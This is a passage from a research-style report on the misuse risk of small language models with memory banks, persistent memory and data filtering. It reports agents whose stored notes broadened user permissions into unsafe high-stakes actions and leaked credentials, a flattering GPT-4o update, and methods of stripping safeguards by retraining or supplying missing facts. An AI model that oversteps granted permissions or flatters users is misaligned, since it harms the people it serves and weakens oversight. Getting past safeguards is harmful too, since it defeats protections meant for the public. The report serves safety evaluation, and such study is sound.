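Research on persistent memory is less informative about misuse, because the main experiments involve people with no bad intentions. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) simulated assistants for a medical practice and a university registrar, and others that handled real emails from the energy company Enron. They gave each assistant the same 40 requests repeatedly as its stored history grew. They also ran each request without memory to identify the violations that the stored records had caused.

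In the medical and university settings, memory systems that searched widely through old records eventually caused violations on 30% to 50% of requests. Systems that used mainly recent records stayed at around 10% to 20%. These figures overstate how often an ordinary office would see such errors, because the researchers chose requests that had caused trouble in a trial run. However, randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend.

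They then tested agents that can run commands and edit files on a computer. As harmless notes built up, the agents became more likely to expose passwords and other credentials. The agents ran on three Claude models and GPT-5.4, commercial models that run in data centres, so the results don't show how a small model would behave.

*The Memory Trap*, by Liang and colleagues, also tested frontier models with well-meaning users. In one experiment, users told an agent to stop asking for confirmation during minor chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. The agent wrote a note about this and kept it for later tasks, some of which involved large payments. With such notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took unsafe actions in 35% to 81% of simulated high-stakes tasks, depending on the model and type of task, compared with less than 1% without notes. The researchers judged that 93% of the notes stated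 a broader permission than the user had given.

Neither study measures whether memory helps someone who means harm, and neither tests a small model with added knowledge. An attacker could still exploit the same weaknesses, for instance by sending a false invoice to an assistant that has stopped checking payments. The danger there would come from the assistant's access and poor judgement, not from how many facts it can recall.

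### When recall itself is the harm

Some misuse requires little beyond the recalled information. A stalker who gets a person's address from a model needs no special equipment and hardly any reasoning to use it. In a training-data extraction attack, someone might test what a model has memorised by giving it the beginning of a text in its training data and checking whether it supplies the rest.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) studied memorisation by training models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on web text with added material, including made-up biographies. Some added items appeared once and others up to 256 times. The risk of memorisation depended on how often an item appeared relative to the size of the training set, so a password that appears once is easier to extract from a model trained on a small collection than from one trained on a larger collection. Models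 could also forget sensitive text that appeared only early in training.

Larger models generally memorise more. *Memory Dial* (Zhang and Emami, 2026) trained models with 82 million to 27 billion parameters on a few test questions, using a setting that increased the pressure to memorise. Raising the setting from zero to its maximum improved accuracy on those questions by roughly 10 points in the smallest model and 21 in the largest. But OPT-250M, with about a hundredth of the largest model's parameters, gained 17, while TinyLLaMA, with 1.1 billion, gained only 11. The experiment measured how models respond to extra pressure, not how much personal data an attacker could extract. However, Zhang and Emami also cite earlier research in which memorisation increased with model size. Small size therefore gives some protection, but size is an unreliable guide when the models differ in other ways.

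A memory bank could reduce that protection. Each third-level group in Apple's bank covers about 780,000 of the 3.2 billion training documents, so a page's share of the data used to train its third-level block is about 4,000 times its share of the whole collection. Pages on other subjects are also less likely to overwrite what the block learned from that page. By the reasoning in *Hubble*, both changes should make memorisation more likely.

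The blocks are small, however. Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a third-level block in the 160-million-parameter model could hold an average of only 4 bits per document, less than one letter of ordinary text, so it couldn't memorise most pages word for word. It might still memorise a passage that occurs many times within its group. Testing for this would require planting made-up personal details in the training data, as Wei and colleagues did, and comparing models with and without memory.

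Separate storage may also help protect privacy, which Pouransari and colleagues list among the potential benefits of their design. *Co-LMLM* (2026) describes a model that keeps facts in an external memory, from which a developer can delete individual entries. In a test of forgetting personal facts, deletion made the model statistically indistinguishable from one that had never learned them, without damaging its other abilities. An ordinary model stores such facts mixed in with everything else it has learned, so they are much harder to remove.

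A different danger is profiling, which means combining records about a person to work out things they haven't revealed, such as an illness or a daily routine. For example, an employer could ask an assistant to search two years of messages for signs that someone plans to leave. The assistant would need in-context recall and some ability to draw conclusions, but little stored knowledge. A small model may be good enough, particularly if a retrieval system finds the relevant messages. In early experiments, Wei and colleagues found that small models trained on chat histories indirectly revealed the traits of the people in them.

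In *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, DeChant (2025) warns that agents with detailed memories of past events could invade people's privacy and contribute to mass surveillance. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) cite research in which attackers obtained private information from an agent's memory without seeing the system's inner workings. They caution that such experiments don't show how common the problem is in real products.

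DeChant proposes that users should be able to read and delete an agent's memories, and to detach them from the rest of the system. This would help a user who wants to remove a medical diagnosis from an assistant's notes, but not an employee whose employer uses the records to profile them, because the employer would be the user with the power to delete those records.

### What a search engine already provides

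Most facts in a general memory bank are easy to find elsewhere, so f₀ is already high. Apple trained its banks on web documents, many of which a search engine can presumably find. Indira Saravanan and Fraser similarly argue that their own set of dangerous questions introduces no new knowledge because the answers come from Wikipedia. A user who can give a model the right article could also get the answer by reading it.

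People can also connect a small model to a search tool. Search raised GPT-5.4 Mini's score on the dangerous-goods questions by about 50 points, while a memory bank adds about four points on Apple's general knowledge tests. The two figures come from different tasks, but they suggest that developers who worry about giving small models access to facts should worry at least as much about search.

People could already research general knowledge privately without a memory bank. Web searches leave records, but someone can read a downloaded copy of Wikipedia offline without anyone else knowing, just as they can use a memory bank. The copy of English Wikipedia that Pouransari and colleagues used takes up half as much storage as the memory bank they compared it with. The bank is more convenient because the model can answer from it directly.

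A better reason not to treat public facts as harmless is that a model can provide real help by selecting and connecting them. A search engine is most useful to people who already know what to look for, and the novices studied by Zhang and colleagues did far worse with the internet alone than with frontier models. Whether a small model with a memory bank could provide the same help depends largely on its reasoning, which Apple's bank does little to improve. Added recall is therefore likely to become more dangerous as small models get better at reasoning, even if the facts in the bank stay the same.

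Better recall can also improve safety by reducing false answers. When researchers switched off the external memory in *Co-LMLM*, the model's factual statements became substantially less accurate. A nurse who asks about a drug dose is safer with the memory on, because without it the nurse might trust a mistake. Someone planning a poisoning would also get a more reliable answer, but could probably find the dose in a reference book.

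## Can training data or deployment guardrails keep the risk low?

A small model with unusually good recall could still have a low misuse risk if its memory bank was trained on data that contained nothing dangerous, or if guardrails in the surrounding system stop people from retrieving the dangerous knowledge it holds.

### Four claims about training data

Developers who cite their training data as a reason for low risk may mean that the data are public, that they had a legal right to use them, that a filter removed low-quality text, or that the data contain no hazardous knowledge. Only the last of these claims directly concerns misuse, but short risk statements tend not to distinguish between them. Kricheli and colleagues, for example, describe their training texts as public and prefiltered.

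Public data can contain plenty of knowledge that could be misused. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) searched about 410 million web documents from DCLM, a public collection, for specialist terms related to biological threats. About 8.4% of the documents contained at least two of the terms. Most of these were probably harmless, since the list included words such as "bioinformatics", but a much more selective check still flagged nearly 1%, or almost 4 million documents. Pouransari and colleagues trained Apple's memory banks on a version of the same collection. One safety benefit of using public data is that outsiders can run this kind of search.

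Text that a developer has a legal right to use can still contain information that someone could misuse. For example, a virology paper with an open licence can describe a technique that would help to make a virus more dangerous.

Filtering for quality may increase the share of specialist knowledge in training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, chose FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of a large web collection, to give small models enough medical text to learn from. Even models with 1.8 billion parameters had done poorly on medical tests after training on the ordinary collection. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that worthless text crowds out useful facts.

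Some developers filter training data for safety without targeting hazardous knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data from the Beam language model's training text. These steps reduce memorisation and protect privacy, but a clear description of a dangerous experiment could pass all three filters. The report leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future training.

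The claim that the data contain nothing hazardous is strongest for a model trained from scratch on one narrow subject, such as the artificial maths problems that Krestnikov used. The developer knows what went into the data and doesn't have to search it for hazardous material. With a broad collection, even a very good filter misses some hazardous documents. If there are a million and the filter catches 98%, the model still trains on 20,000 of them.

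Narrow further training doesn't support the same claim. In *LEAD*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) trained general-purpose models, including ones with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, to solve maths problems in fewer words. The released maths-focused models started with everything the original models had learned, and training on maths gives no reason to think they lost it.

### Removing dangerous biology

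O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested the effect of removing hazardous documents from training data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion tokens came from web pages, and the last 50 billion included more scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and practice questions. The models had the same design and differed in which documents the filter removed.

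To build the filter, the researchers had a language model extract 6,178 specialist terms from about 15,000 papers on dangerous topics. The simple version drops any document with at least two of these terms. The more selective version passes such documents to a classifier, which decides which to drop. In a test on labelled documents, the list of terms caught 98% of the relevant ones, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Even the more selective version added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

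They tested the models on the biology questions from WMDP. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full set, so they left out 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder test, in which the model never sees the options side by side and the researchers compare how probable it finds each answer. The table gives the results, with MMLU as a measure of general knowledge:

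| Filter in first stage | Filter in second stage | Multiple choice | Harder test | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Word list | List and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| List and classifier | Word list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% |
| Guessing | | 25% | 25% | 25% |

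The share of multiple-choice questions that the models could answer, corrected for guessing, fell from 24% to between 12% and 16%. On the harder test, it fell from 15% to almost zero. General knowledge dropped by less than two points.

The unfiltered model had little knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it scored about 50% on the full set of questions, and they acknowledge that other open models of this size are stronger. A model with more training might learn more from the documents that the filter missed.

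They then tried to put the knowledge back by retraining the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of related biology papers. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with earlier safeguards added after the main training. Retraining on harmless Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the added safeguards. They also trained models on deliberately false biology, but this brought no clear further benefit.

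Resistance to retraining is especially valuable in an open-weight model. But each attempt took only about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not very much. Someone who can retrain a model could continue for longer at little extra cost. The researchers think collecting good text would be harder, since the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make. It is uncertain how much protection this gives, because the link between the effort of collecting hazardous text and the success of retraining isn't well understood.

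### Supplying the missing information

Filtering facts out of a model's training data stops being a protection when someone supplies those facts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then asked each question with and without the abstract. When given the abstract, both the filtered and unfiltered models did well. Filtering had removed stored knowledge, but the models could still use information in the prompt.

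A second safeguard, circuit breaking, partly closed this gap by further training the model to scramble its internal processing of text on a chosen subject. Filtered models with circuit breaking tended not to answer correctly even when the abstract contained the answer. However, no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

For a model with retrieval, a claim about training data covers only part of the system. A developer could remove every dangerous document from the training data and then connect the model to a search tool that finds the same documents on the web. O'Brien and colleagues note that such a model would probably offer limited help, because a person could use the search tool directly, though it could help more when the hard part is choosing and connecting documents.

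Replaceable memory raises a similar problem, because developers can add a memory bank to a finished model, as Apple's tests showed. Someone could in principle attach a bank trained on unfiltered text to a filtered model. The experiment with abstracts doesn't show that this would work, because it supplied readable text instead of parameters. Training the bank would also take a lot of compute. Each of Apple's added banks took 1.1 trillion tokens to train, about 3,600 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used in their retraining test.

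But if one person published such a bank, anyone else using the same model could download it. A developer who argues that risk is low because the training data are harmless should therefore describe the data used to build both the anchor and the bank, but can't vouch for banks that other people make later.

### Newer ways to filter

Keeping or dropping whole documents is crude when only one sentence concerns the filtered subject, such as a mention of food poisoning in a web article about growing vegetables. Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens instead. A small classifier marks the tokens related to a subject, and the stricter version of the method replaces them with a blank placeholder before the model trains on the text. The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

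They measured the effect as a slowdown,

S = C_filtered / C_matched

where C_filtered is the compute used to train the filtered model and C_matched is the compute after which an unfiltered model predicts medical text equally well. For the largest models, S was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with the stricter form of token filtering. On two medical exams, filtered models scored close to chance, and one wrote that bone cysts are "a type of bacteria". The slowdown was smaller in smaller models. They gain less from filtering, though they also have less specialist knowledge to lose.

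Rathi and Radford tested whether filtering leaves a model too ignorant to recognise what it should refuse. They trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model with the stricter token filtering refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable rise in refusals of other questions. The model with document filtering refused other questions almost as often as medical ones. Token filtering and refusal training can therefore work together, at least as long as no one removes the refusals.

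Their retraining test is less encouraging about document filtering. It compared token removal and document filtering with unlearning, which trains a finished model to forget a subject. Restoring the largest model's normal medical performance took 13 times as many training tokens after token removal as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) found a bigger advantage for document filtering over unlearning in a model with 254 million parameters. Relearning biology took 85 to 92 million tokens after filtering and 13 million after unlearning. The durability of filtering varies so much between studies that a developer can't assume a new model will resist relearning as well as the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

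Every filter makes mistakes, and Rathi and Radford found that even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Such mistakes do less harm if training on a subject is confined to a part of the model that can be removed. Shilov and colleagues let texts labelled as biology change only a reserved part of the model, which they deleted after training. Roland and colleagues use removable modules in a similar way, and tested them with half of the training text unlabelled by subject. On the restricted subjects, the model trained with ordinary filtering still predicted text as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training, compared with 60% for the model with its modules removed. Roland and colleagues think that once a module has specialised in virology, unlabelled virology texts also mostly change that module.

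Both methods require training a model from scratch. Jin and colleagues designed their removable experts for existing models, which would suit a developer who builds on someone else's model. They point out that methods that suppress knowledge in shared parameters can fail after ordinary retraining on unrelated text.

Filtering training data also works better against some harms than others. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude from earlier studies that filtering protects more durably when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It has been less effective against toxic language or a model's willingness to help with harmful requests, and one attempt to filter the training data of gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was ineffective. It is unclear whether filtering can limit cyberattacks, because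 attack and defence rely on much of the same knowledge. There is also little harmful text to remove in the case of phishing.

### Withholding part of a memory bank

Apple's memory bank already sorts knowledge by subject, so a developer might be able to withhold a subject without training a new model. Pouransari and colleagues tried this with the atomic numbers of the elements. Their 410-million-parameter model got 70% of them right with its full bank of 12.7 billion parameters. When they blocked the one-sixteenth of the bank that best matched the questions, accuracy fell to 20%. They call the result preliminary and present it as promising for privacy, not as a defence against misuse.

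A developer could try to withhold hazardous topics in the same way, but some of the knowledge would probably remain in the anchor model, which trains on every document. Shilov et al. and Roland et al. reduce this problem by limiting how much restricted texts can change the shared parameters, but Apple's main method has no such limit. A developer could instead train the anchor on filtered text and freeze it before training the bank. In Apple's tests on the 160-million-parameter model, freezing the anchor lowered the average score on knowledge questions only slightly, from 40.3% to 39.2%.

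The bank's groups also reflect subject rather than danger, and the 16 largest cover an average of about 200 million documents each. If the group that includes pathogen research also includes vaccination advice and food safety, withholding it would make the model worse for many harmless users. Withholding a smaller group would do less damage, but relevant material might remain elsewhere in the bank, such as in parts trained on news reports or lecture notes. The result for atomic numbers doesn't show how much other chemistry the model lost with them.

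A developer who can identify dangerous documents well enough to withhold the right part of a memory bank could also leave those documents out of training. Withholding is more useful than leaving them out when some people, such as the staff of a vaccine laboratory, need the knowledge and others should not have it.

Whether blocking parts of the bank works also depends on who controls it. If a company runs the model on its own computers, users can't reach the parts the company blocks. But if anyone can download the whole bank, users can switch off the block, because it is only a software setting. The developer would then have to delete the hazardous parts before publishing the rest, as Roland and colleagues suggest for their modules.

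*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) raises the objection that withholding parameters undermines the purpose of an open-weight release. This is a real loss for researchers who want to study the complete model, but someone who wants an assistant on a phone would hardly notice that detailed virology was missing.

Deletion gives less protection if users can add memories. Pouransari and colleagues suggest that organisations could add memories made from their own private documents. Someone with suitable text and enough computing power might use the same feature to rebuild what the developer deleted. A company that hosts the model can check or forbid such additions, but the publisher of a downloadable model can't.

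### Hosted and downloaded models

What other guardrails can do also depends on who controls the computer running the model. A company that hosts a model can filter requests and answers, keep logs, check who its customers are and suspend accounts. It can also withdraw a bad version, as OpenAI did in 2025 after an update to GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering and outside testers found that it encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month and which OpenAI can't take back.

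Hosting alone doesn't make a model safe, because people have found easy ways around the filters on hosted models too, as Rathi and Radford note. But a provider that discovers a workaround can improve the filter for all users at once.

Someone who runs a downloaded model can leave out the filters, and a small model's own refusals offer little protection. The 8-billion-parameter Llama had a 98% compliance rate without its guardrails. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of open-weight language models that people have modified to disable safeguards, which shows that developers have little reason to rely on safeguards staying in place. The number doesn't measure misuse, because many of those people may only want a model that refuses less.

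A recommendation that deployers add or keep safeguards passes the duty to people who may not carry it out. In their paper on LEAD, Wei and colleagues answer "No" to the NeurIPS question on safeguards, explaining that they release their maths models without access restrictions or dedicated safeguards. They recommend that deployers keep the original models' safeguards. Their answer is candid and more informative than a "Yes" based on a model's small size, but the recommendation assumes that the original safeguards still work after the maths training. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which harmless retraining made models more likely to produce harmful output, so the released models would need to be tested again.

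The recommendation can still help, because many people use models only through somebody else's product. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people want to misuse a small model, 900 through products such as a shop's chatbot and 100 by downloading it. If every product has a filter that stops 90% of the people who try to misuse the model through it, 190 of the 1,000 get through. If only half of the 900 encounter such a filter, 595 get through.

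In both cases, the filters do not affect the 100 who download the model, and they are probably the most capable and determined. Deployers' guardrails are therefore a better reason to expect little casual misuse than little serious misuse.

### Guardrails for memory

Memory needs guardrails of its own, since a filter on today's conversation doesn't control what a system keeps from earlier ones or fetches from elsewhere. The main options are deletion, retention limits and access control, and all of them are easier to enforce on a hosted system:

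| Guardrail | Hosted system | Downloaded system |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The provider can remove a note, document or memory block for all users | Existing copies keep it |
| Retention limit | The provider can erase old records automatically | The user can turn the limit off |
| Access control | The provider can decide who uses which memories | Anyone with the files can use all of them |

Deletion works only if it removes the information from every place it is stored. If an assistant has noted a customer's illness, erasing the note is enough, unless the developer has also trained the model on the conversation. For memory banks, Pouransari and colleagues propose deleting or updating the blocks linked to particular training data. Their blocking test only partly supports this, because the model still got a fifth of the atomic numbers right. If someone's address survived in the anchor model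 in the same way, deleting a block wouldn't protect that person. Separate entries, such as those in *Co-LMLM*, are easier to delete completely.

A retention limit erases records after a set time, whether or not anyone asks. With a 30-day limit, an employer who tried to profile staff from their old messages would find only those from the last month. A limit may also reduce accidents, since Al-Tawaha and colleagues saw fewer violations in systems that used mainly recent records. But it would also erase useful records, such as an allergy that a user mentioned last year. Retention limits don't affect the knowledge in a memory bank, which comes from training rather than use.

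Access control limits who can use a memory. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026) describes a version for mixture-of-experts models, in which some experts are private. The system checks a user's authorisation outside the conversation, so nobody can unlock the private experts by claiming to be an administrator. If the authorisation is missing or faulty, those experts stay off. The design depends on attackers being unable to change the model's parameters or the computer that runs it. That is a reasonable assumption for a well-protected hosted model, but anyone who downloads a copy can change both.

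Retrieval and other tools need separate authorisation under this design. The experiment with abstracts suggests that a provider restricts very little if it blocks a model's knowledge of virology but lets every user search a virology database. Building on that result, O'Brien and colleagues propose that a provider could host a model trained on filtered data and let only trusted users connect it to a database of knowledge that has both good and harmful uses. A vaccine laboratory could then use the same model as the public, but with access to the database. This requires a provider to guard the database and check the users, and a small model running on someone's own laptop has no such provider.

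## What evidence would justify a low-risk judgement?

No provider watches over a model once it has been downloaded, so its developer needs other reasons to call the misuse risk low. In aviation and nuclear power, companies put such reasons into a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough to use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) adapted the idea to AI and explained it with a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant who can't walk yet (an inability argument) or is in jail (an argument that relies on guardrails). To extend the analogy, an argument from low marginal risk would be that more skilled robbers are already at large, so one more makes little difference.

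| Justification | What the developer must show | Can it work for a downloadable model? |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model fails at the harmful task, even after people modify it and add tools | Yes |
| Guardrails | People can't get around the restrictions | Only while the developer controls the parameters |
| Low marginal risk | The release adds little to what people can already do | Yes, but the total risk may still be high |

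### Testing for inability

To argue that a model is unable to help with serious harm, a developer first asks a red team, people acting as attackers, how someone could use it to cause such harm. Nobody should build a weapon to test a model, so the red team designs proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that any model capable of helping with the real plan could do. The developer then has to show that the model fails them.

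One success proves that a model has an ability, but a failure can have many causes. The prompt may have been poor, or the model may have refused. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend training the model to do the proxy tasks, ideally on examples worked by people, and checking whether it still fails. In symbols, the developer has to show that

max a(s) + m < T

where a(s) is the model's score in set-up s, the maximum covers every set-up that a determined user could build, T is the score at which the model would be dangerous, and m is a margin of safety. The score of the model as released is only one value of a(s), and the maximum may be much higher. The margin allows for set-ups that nobody has thought of yet, such as a better way of prompting.

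For a model with memory, the test set-ups include its memory bank, a search tool, notes from earlier sessions and any documents the user supplies. Testing for dangerous knowledge without the bank could underestimate the model as badly as testing Apple's model on rare elements without its bank.

Choosing the threshold T is difficult too. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a score above 50% on questions about developing biological weapons. The 1-billion-parameter Llama that Dombrowski and colleagues tested scored above 50% on WMDP's biology questions, yet few people would call it a weapons risk. A low threshold on easy questions would classify harmless models as dangerous, so a developer has to explain why a particular score on a particular test matters.

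According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), early safety cases for the most advanced models will probably rely on the models' inability to cause serious harm, but later ones will need other arguments as the models cross dangerous thresholds. Small models should cross those thresholds later, so inability is a more natural argument for them.

### Guardrails and comparisons with other models

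An argument from guardrails can concede that the model is capable of harm, but the developer has to repeat the tests with the guardrails on and let the testers try many times. If a filter stops 99% of harmful requests, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a good chance of getting through at least once:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the provider suspends the account after three blocked requests, the chance falls to about 3%. Limiting attempts can therefore help more than slightly improving the filter.

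Clymer and colleagues require a model's parameters to be secure for this argument to hold, and also for the argument that a model will reliably refuse. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) likewise treats publishing a model's parameters as the critical boundary. The developer of a downloadable model can still cite filtered training data, but as evidence that the model is incapable of causing harm.

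For low marginal risk, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a framework in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps. Applied to phishing, they would require a developer to:

1. describe the threat, such as a fraudster who writes emails with a model on a laptop;
2. estimate how much phishing happens without the model;
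3. describe existing defences, such as spam filters;
4. present evidence of what the model adds;
5. consider how hard it would be to defend against that addition;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues think that people disagree about open models partly because earlier studies covered different steps.

Whether a small model appears low-risk depends heavily on what it is compared with. It may add little for someone who can already run a model with 400 billion parameters, but most people can't. For small models, the fairest comparison is usually with the best model that runs on the same hardware.

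Small additions can also add up to a large one. Suppose each of ten successive releases scores three points higher on a test of dangerous knowledge than the best model before it. Every developer could truthfully call its addition small, yet the best available score would have risen by 30 points. Developers should therefore report how capable a model is, as well as how it compares with others.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

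OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in dangerous areas of biology and computer security, to find out how much harm it could do if misused. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

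The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Afterwards it rarely refused, but it kept its general abilities. For biology, they next trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions, as well as laboratory protocols in which it had to find errors inserted by another OpenAI model.

On a test covering the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but the retrained model scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%. A developer who tested only the released version could have mistaken refusal for inability. The retrained model still fell short of experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols, despite training aimed at that skill.

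OpenAI compared the retrained model with o3, which it had already judged to be below its "High" level for biology. A model at the "High" level gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

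OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High level. OpenAI also found that, on most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well. OpenAI therefore had evidence for both inability and low marginal risk, although the inability argument relies on OpenAI's earlier judgement of o3.

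In computer security, retraining the model on 264 hacking puzzles made little difference, and any improvement on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error. Every model the researchers tested, including o3, failed to break into any of the simulated networks without hints. Web browsing helped the model make progress only 4% of the time, whereas in biology most of the gain came from browsing and the removal of refusals. Because tools matter more for some harms than for others, a developer has to test their effect on each.

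Wallace and colleagues used only fairly small training sets and basic tools in their tests. They note that many harmful abilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning, so an attacker might gain more by training the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. A memory bank also adds knowledge, so their results offer little reassurance about a model whose users can attach a new one.

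Wallace and colleagues tested only the larger model, reasonably assuming that the smaller one is less capable. A small laboratory could save money in the same way if someone had already tested a larger model with the same training data, but this would not work if the small model had a memory bank and the larger one didn't. They warn that, if progress continues, even small open models could reach the High level.

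### Gemma 3 and Meta's Code World Model

Google normally uses tests of its more capable models to help judge its weaker ones. But for Gemma 3, released in March 2025 in sizes from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, it also tested the models specifically for misuse in making harmful substances, because their performance in science and mathematics had improved. It reported a low level of risk. Improvement in a relevant ability is a better reason to test a model than its size, because a new model can be more capable than an older one with the same number of parameters.

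Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a programming model with 32 billion parameters, about three times the limit for a small model used here. Meta mainly argued for low marginal risk, comparing the model with three larger open models. In the practical tests, each model had ten attempts at each task, with 15 minutes per attempt:

| Test | Code World Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b |
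|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP questions on computer security | 63.6% | 70.5% | 69.0% | 61.4% |
| Hacking puzzles solved, out of 40 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| Practice machines fully broken into, out of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average share of steps completed on those machines | 41.0% | 54.2% | 53.7% | 41.9% |
| Attacks on compiled programs, out of 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Meta also found that the model did no better than the others on tests of chemistry and biology. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add meaningfully to existing risks.

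The results support that conclusion only roughly. With 10 successes in 40 puzzles, the margin of error from chance alone is about 13 percentage points, so the test could miss a moderate difference between models. Using more puzzles and reporting which ones each model solved would help.

Meta assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in language models, so its evaluation didn't include retraining the model for harmful purposes. But only one expert has to retrain it and publish the result for everyone else to use. Meta acknowledges that harmful retraining would make the evaluation more complete, and that testing with basic tools may miss abilities that would appear with memory, planning and retrieval. A developer of a memory-equipped model would have to include those in its tests.

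The comparison also leaves out who can run each model. Qwen3-Coder has 480 billion parameters, which take up 960 gigabytes at two bytes each. A compressed version of Meta's model can fit on one high-end gaming graphics card. Even if the two models score equally, the smaller one could add to the risk by giving more people access to the same ability.

Such comparisons also go out of date. *CWM* (2025), the model's technical report, summarised the assessment in October 2025, so the comparison models date from that year. Since then, according to Epoch AI, an open-weight model has turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. Measured against the best open models of late 2026, Meta's model would probably add less risk than it did at release, even though the total risk may have grown.

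### Mimir's scores and memorisation audits

Meta's assessment filled a report, while Schneider-Kamp and colleagues take a single sentence to call Mimir's misuse risk marginal because of its small size. That argument depends on small size making the model weak, and their own results are mixed on that point. These are average scores:

| Tests | Mimir v1.5 | Qwen 3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Seven in English | 77.8 | 77.1 |
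| The same without summarising reports | 84.0 | 84.8 |
| Ten in Danish | 63.0 | 53.1 |
| Three in maths and programming | 71.1 | 85.8 |

Mimir's narrow lead over Qwen in English comes from one test, summarising government reports, on which Mimir scored 40.9 and Qwen scored 30.7. Without that test, Qwen leads. Qwen is also clearly better at maths, programming and exam questions, which are closer to the skills needed for weapons work or hacking. Schneider-Kamp and colleagues list limited factual knowledge as a weakness of Mimir, which would have been a better reason to expect low risk than its size.

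It still wouldn't be enough for an inability argument. None of the 20 tests measures dangerous knowledge or how the model responds to harmful requests. Mimir also learned to use tools. Examples of tool use and other multi-step tasks made up 9.5% of the first version's training data, and version 1.5 added data from a project on search agents. A user could therefore make up for some of the model's missing knowledge by connecting it to a search engine, so a proper test would connect it to one too.

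The Danish results complicate the argument from marginal risk. On a test of correcting errors in Danish sentences, Mimir got 92.5% right and Qwen 52.0%. Mimir might be an improvement for someone who wants to write fraudulent messages in Danish on a laptop, even if it adds nothing in English. The improvement may be small in practice, because larger models can also write good Danish. One of them, Gemma 4 31B, produced some of Mimir's Danish training data. A risk statement should still consider the language in which a model is unusually good.

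The two memorisation audits address a different risk. In one, the researchers gave the model 1,000 ordinary prompts and 2,000 targeted prompts that each contained 50 tokens from a training source, and looked for copied passages of at least 50 tokens. The targeted prompts revealed such passages from 0.00022% to 0.015% of the training documents, depending on the type of data.

Those percentages are low partly because of how the researchers calculated them. They used only 500 targeted prompts for each type of data, and one type contained 92 million documents, so they could have found copies of only a small part of it. The share of prompts that produced a long copied passage would be more informative.

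The other audit avoids this problem. The researchers gave the model 64 tokens of training text and checked whether it reproduced the next 64 exactly. It did so in 5,562 of 136.6 million trials, or 0.0041%. Most of the matches weren't prose, and the only match the researchers classed as expressive came from a traditional song. This is good evidence that the model rarely copies text under these conditions, although the researchers note that other extraction methods might work better.

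Both audits tested version 1, but the high scores came from version 1.5, which trained for longer on a larger collection. The audits also focused on data of uncertain copyright status and left out openly licensed text. They are evidence about copyright, so they can't support the separate claim about misuse.

### SYNTH's active parameters and encyclopaedic data

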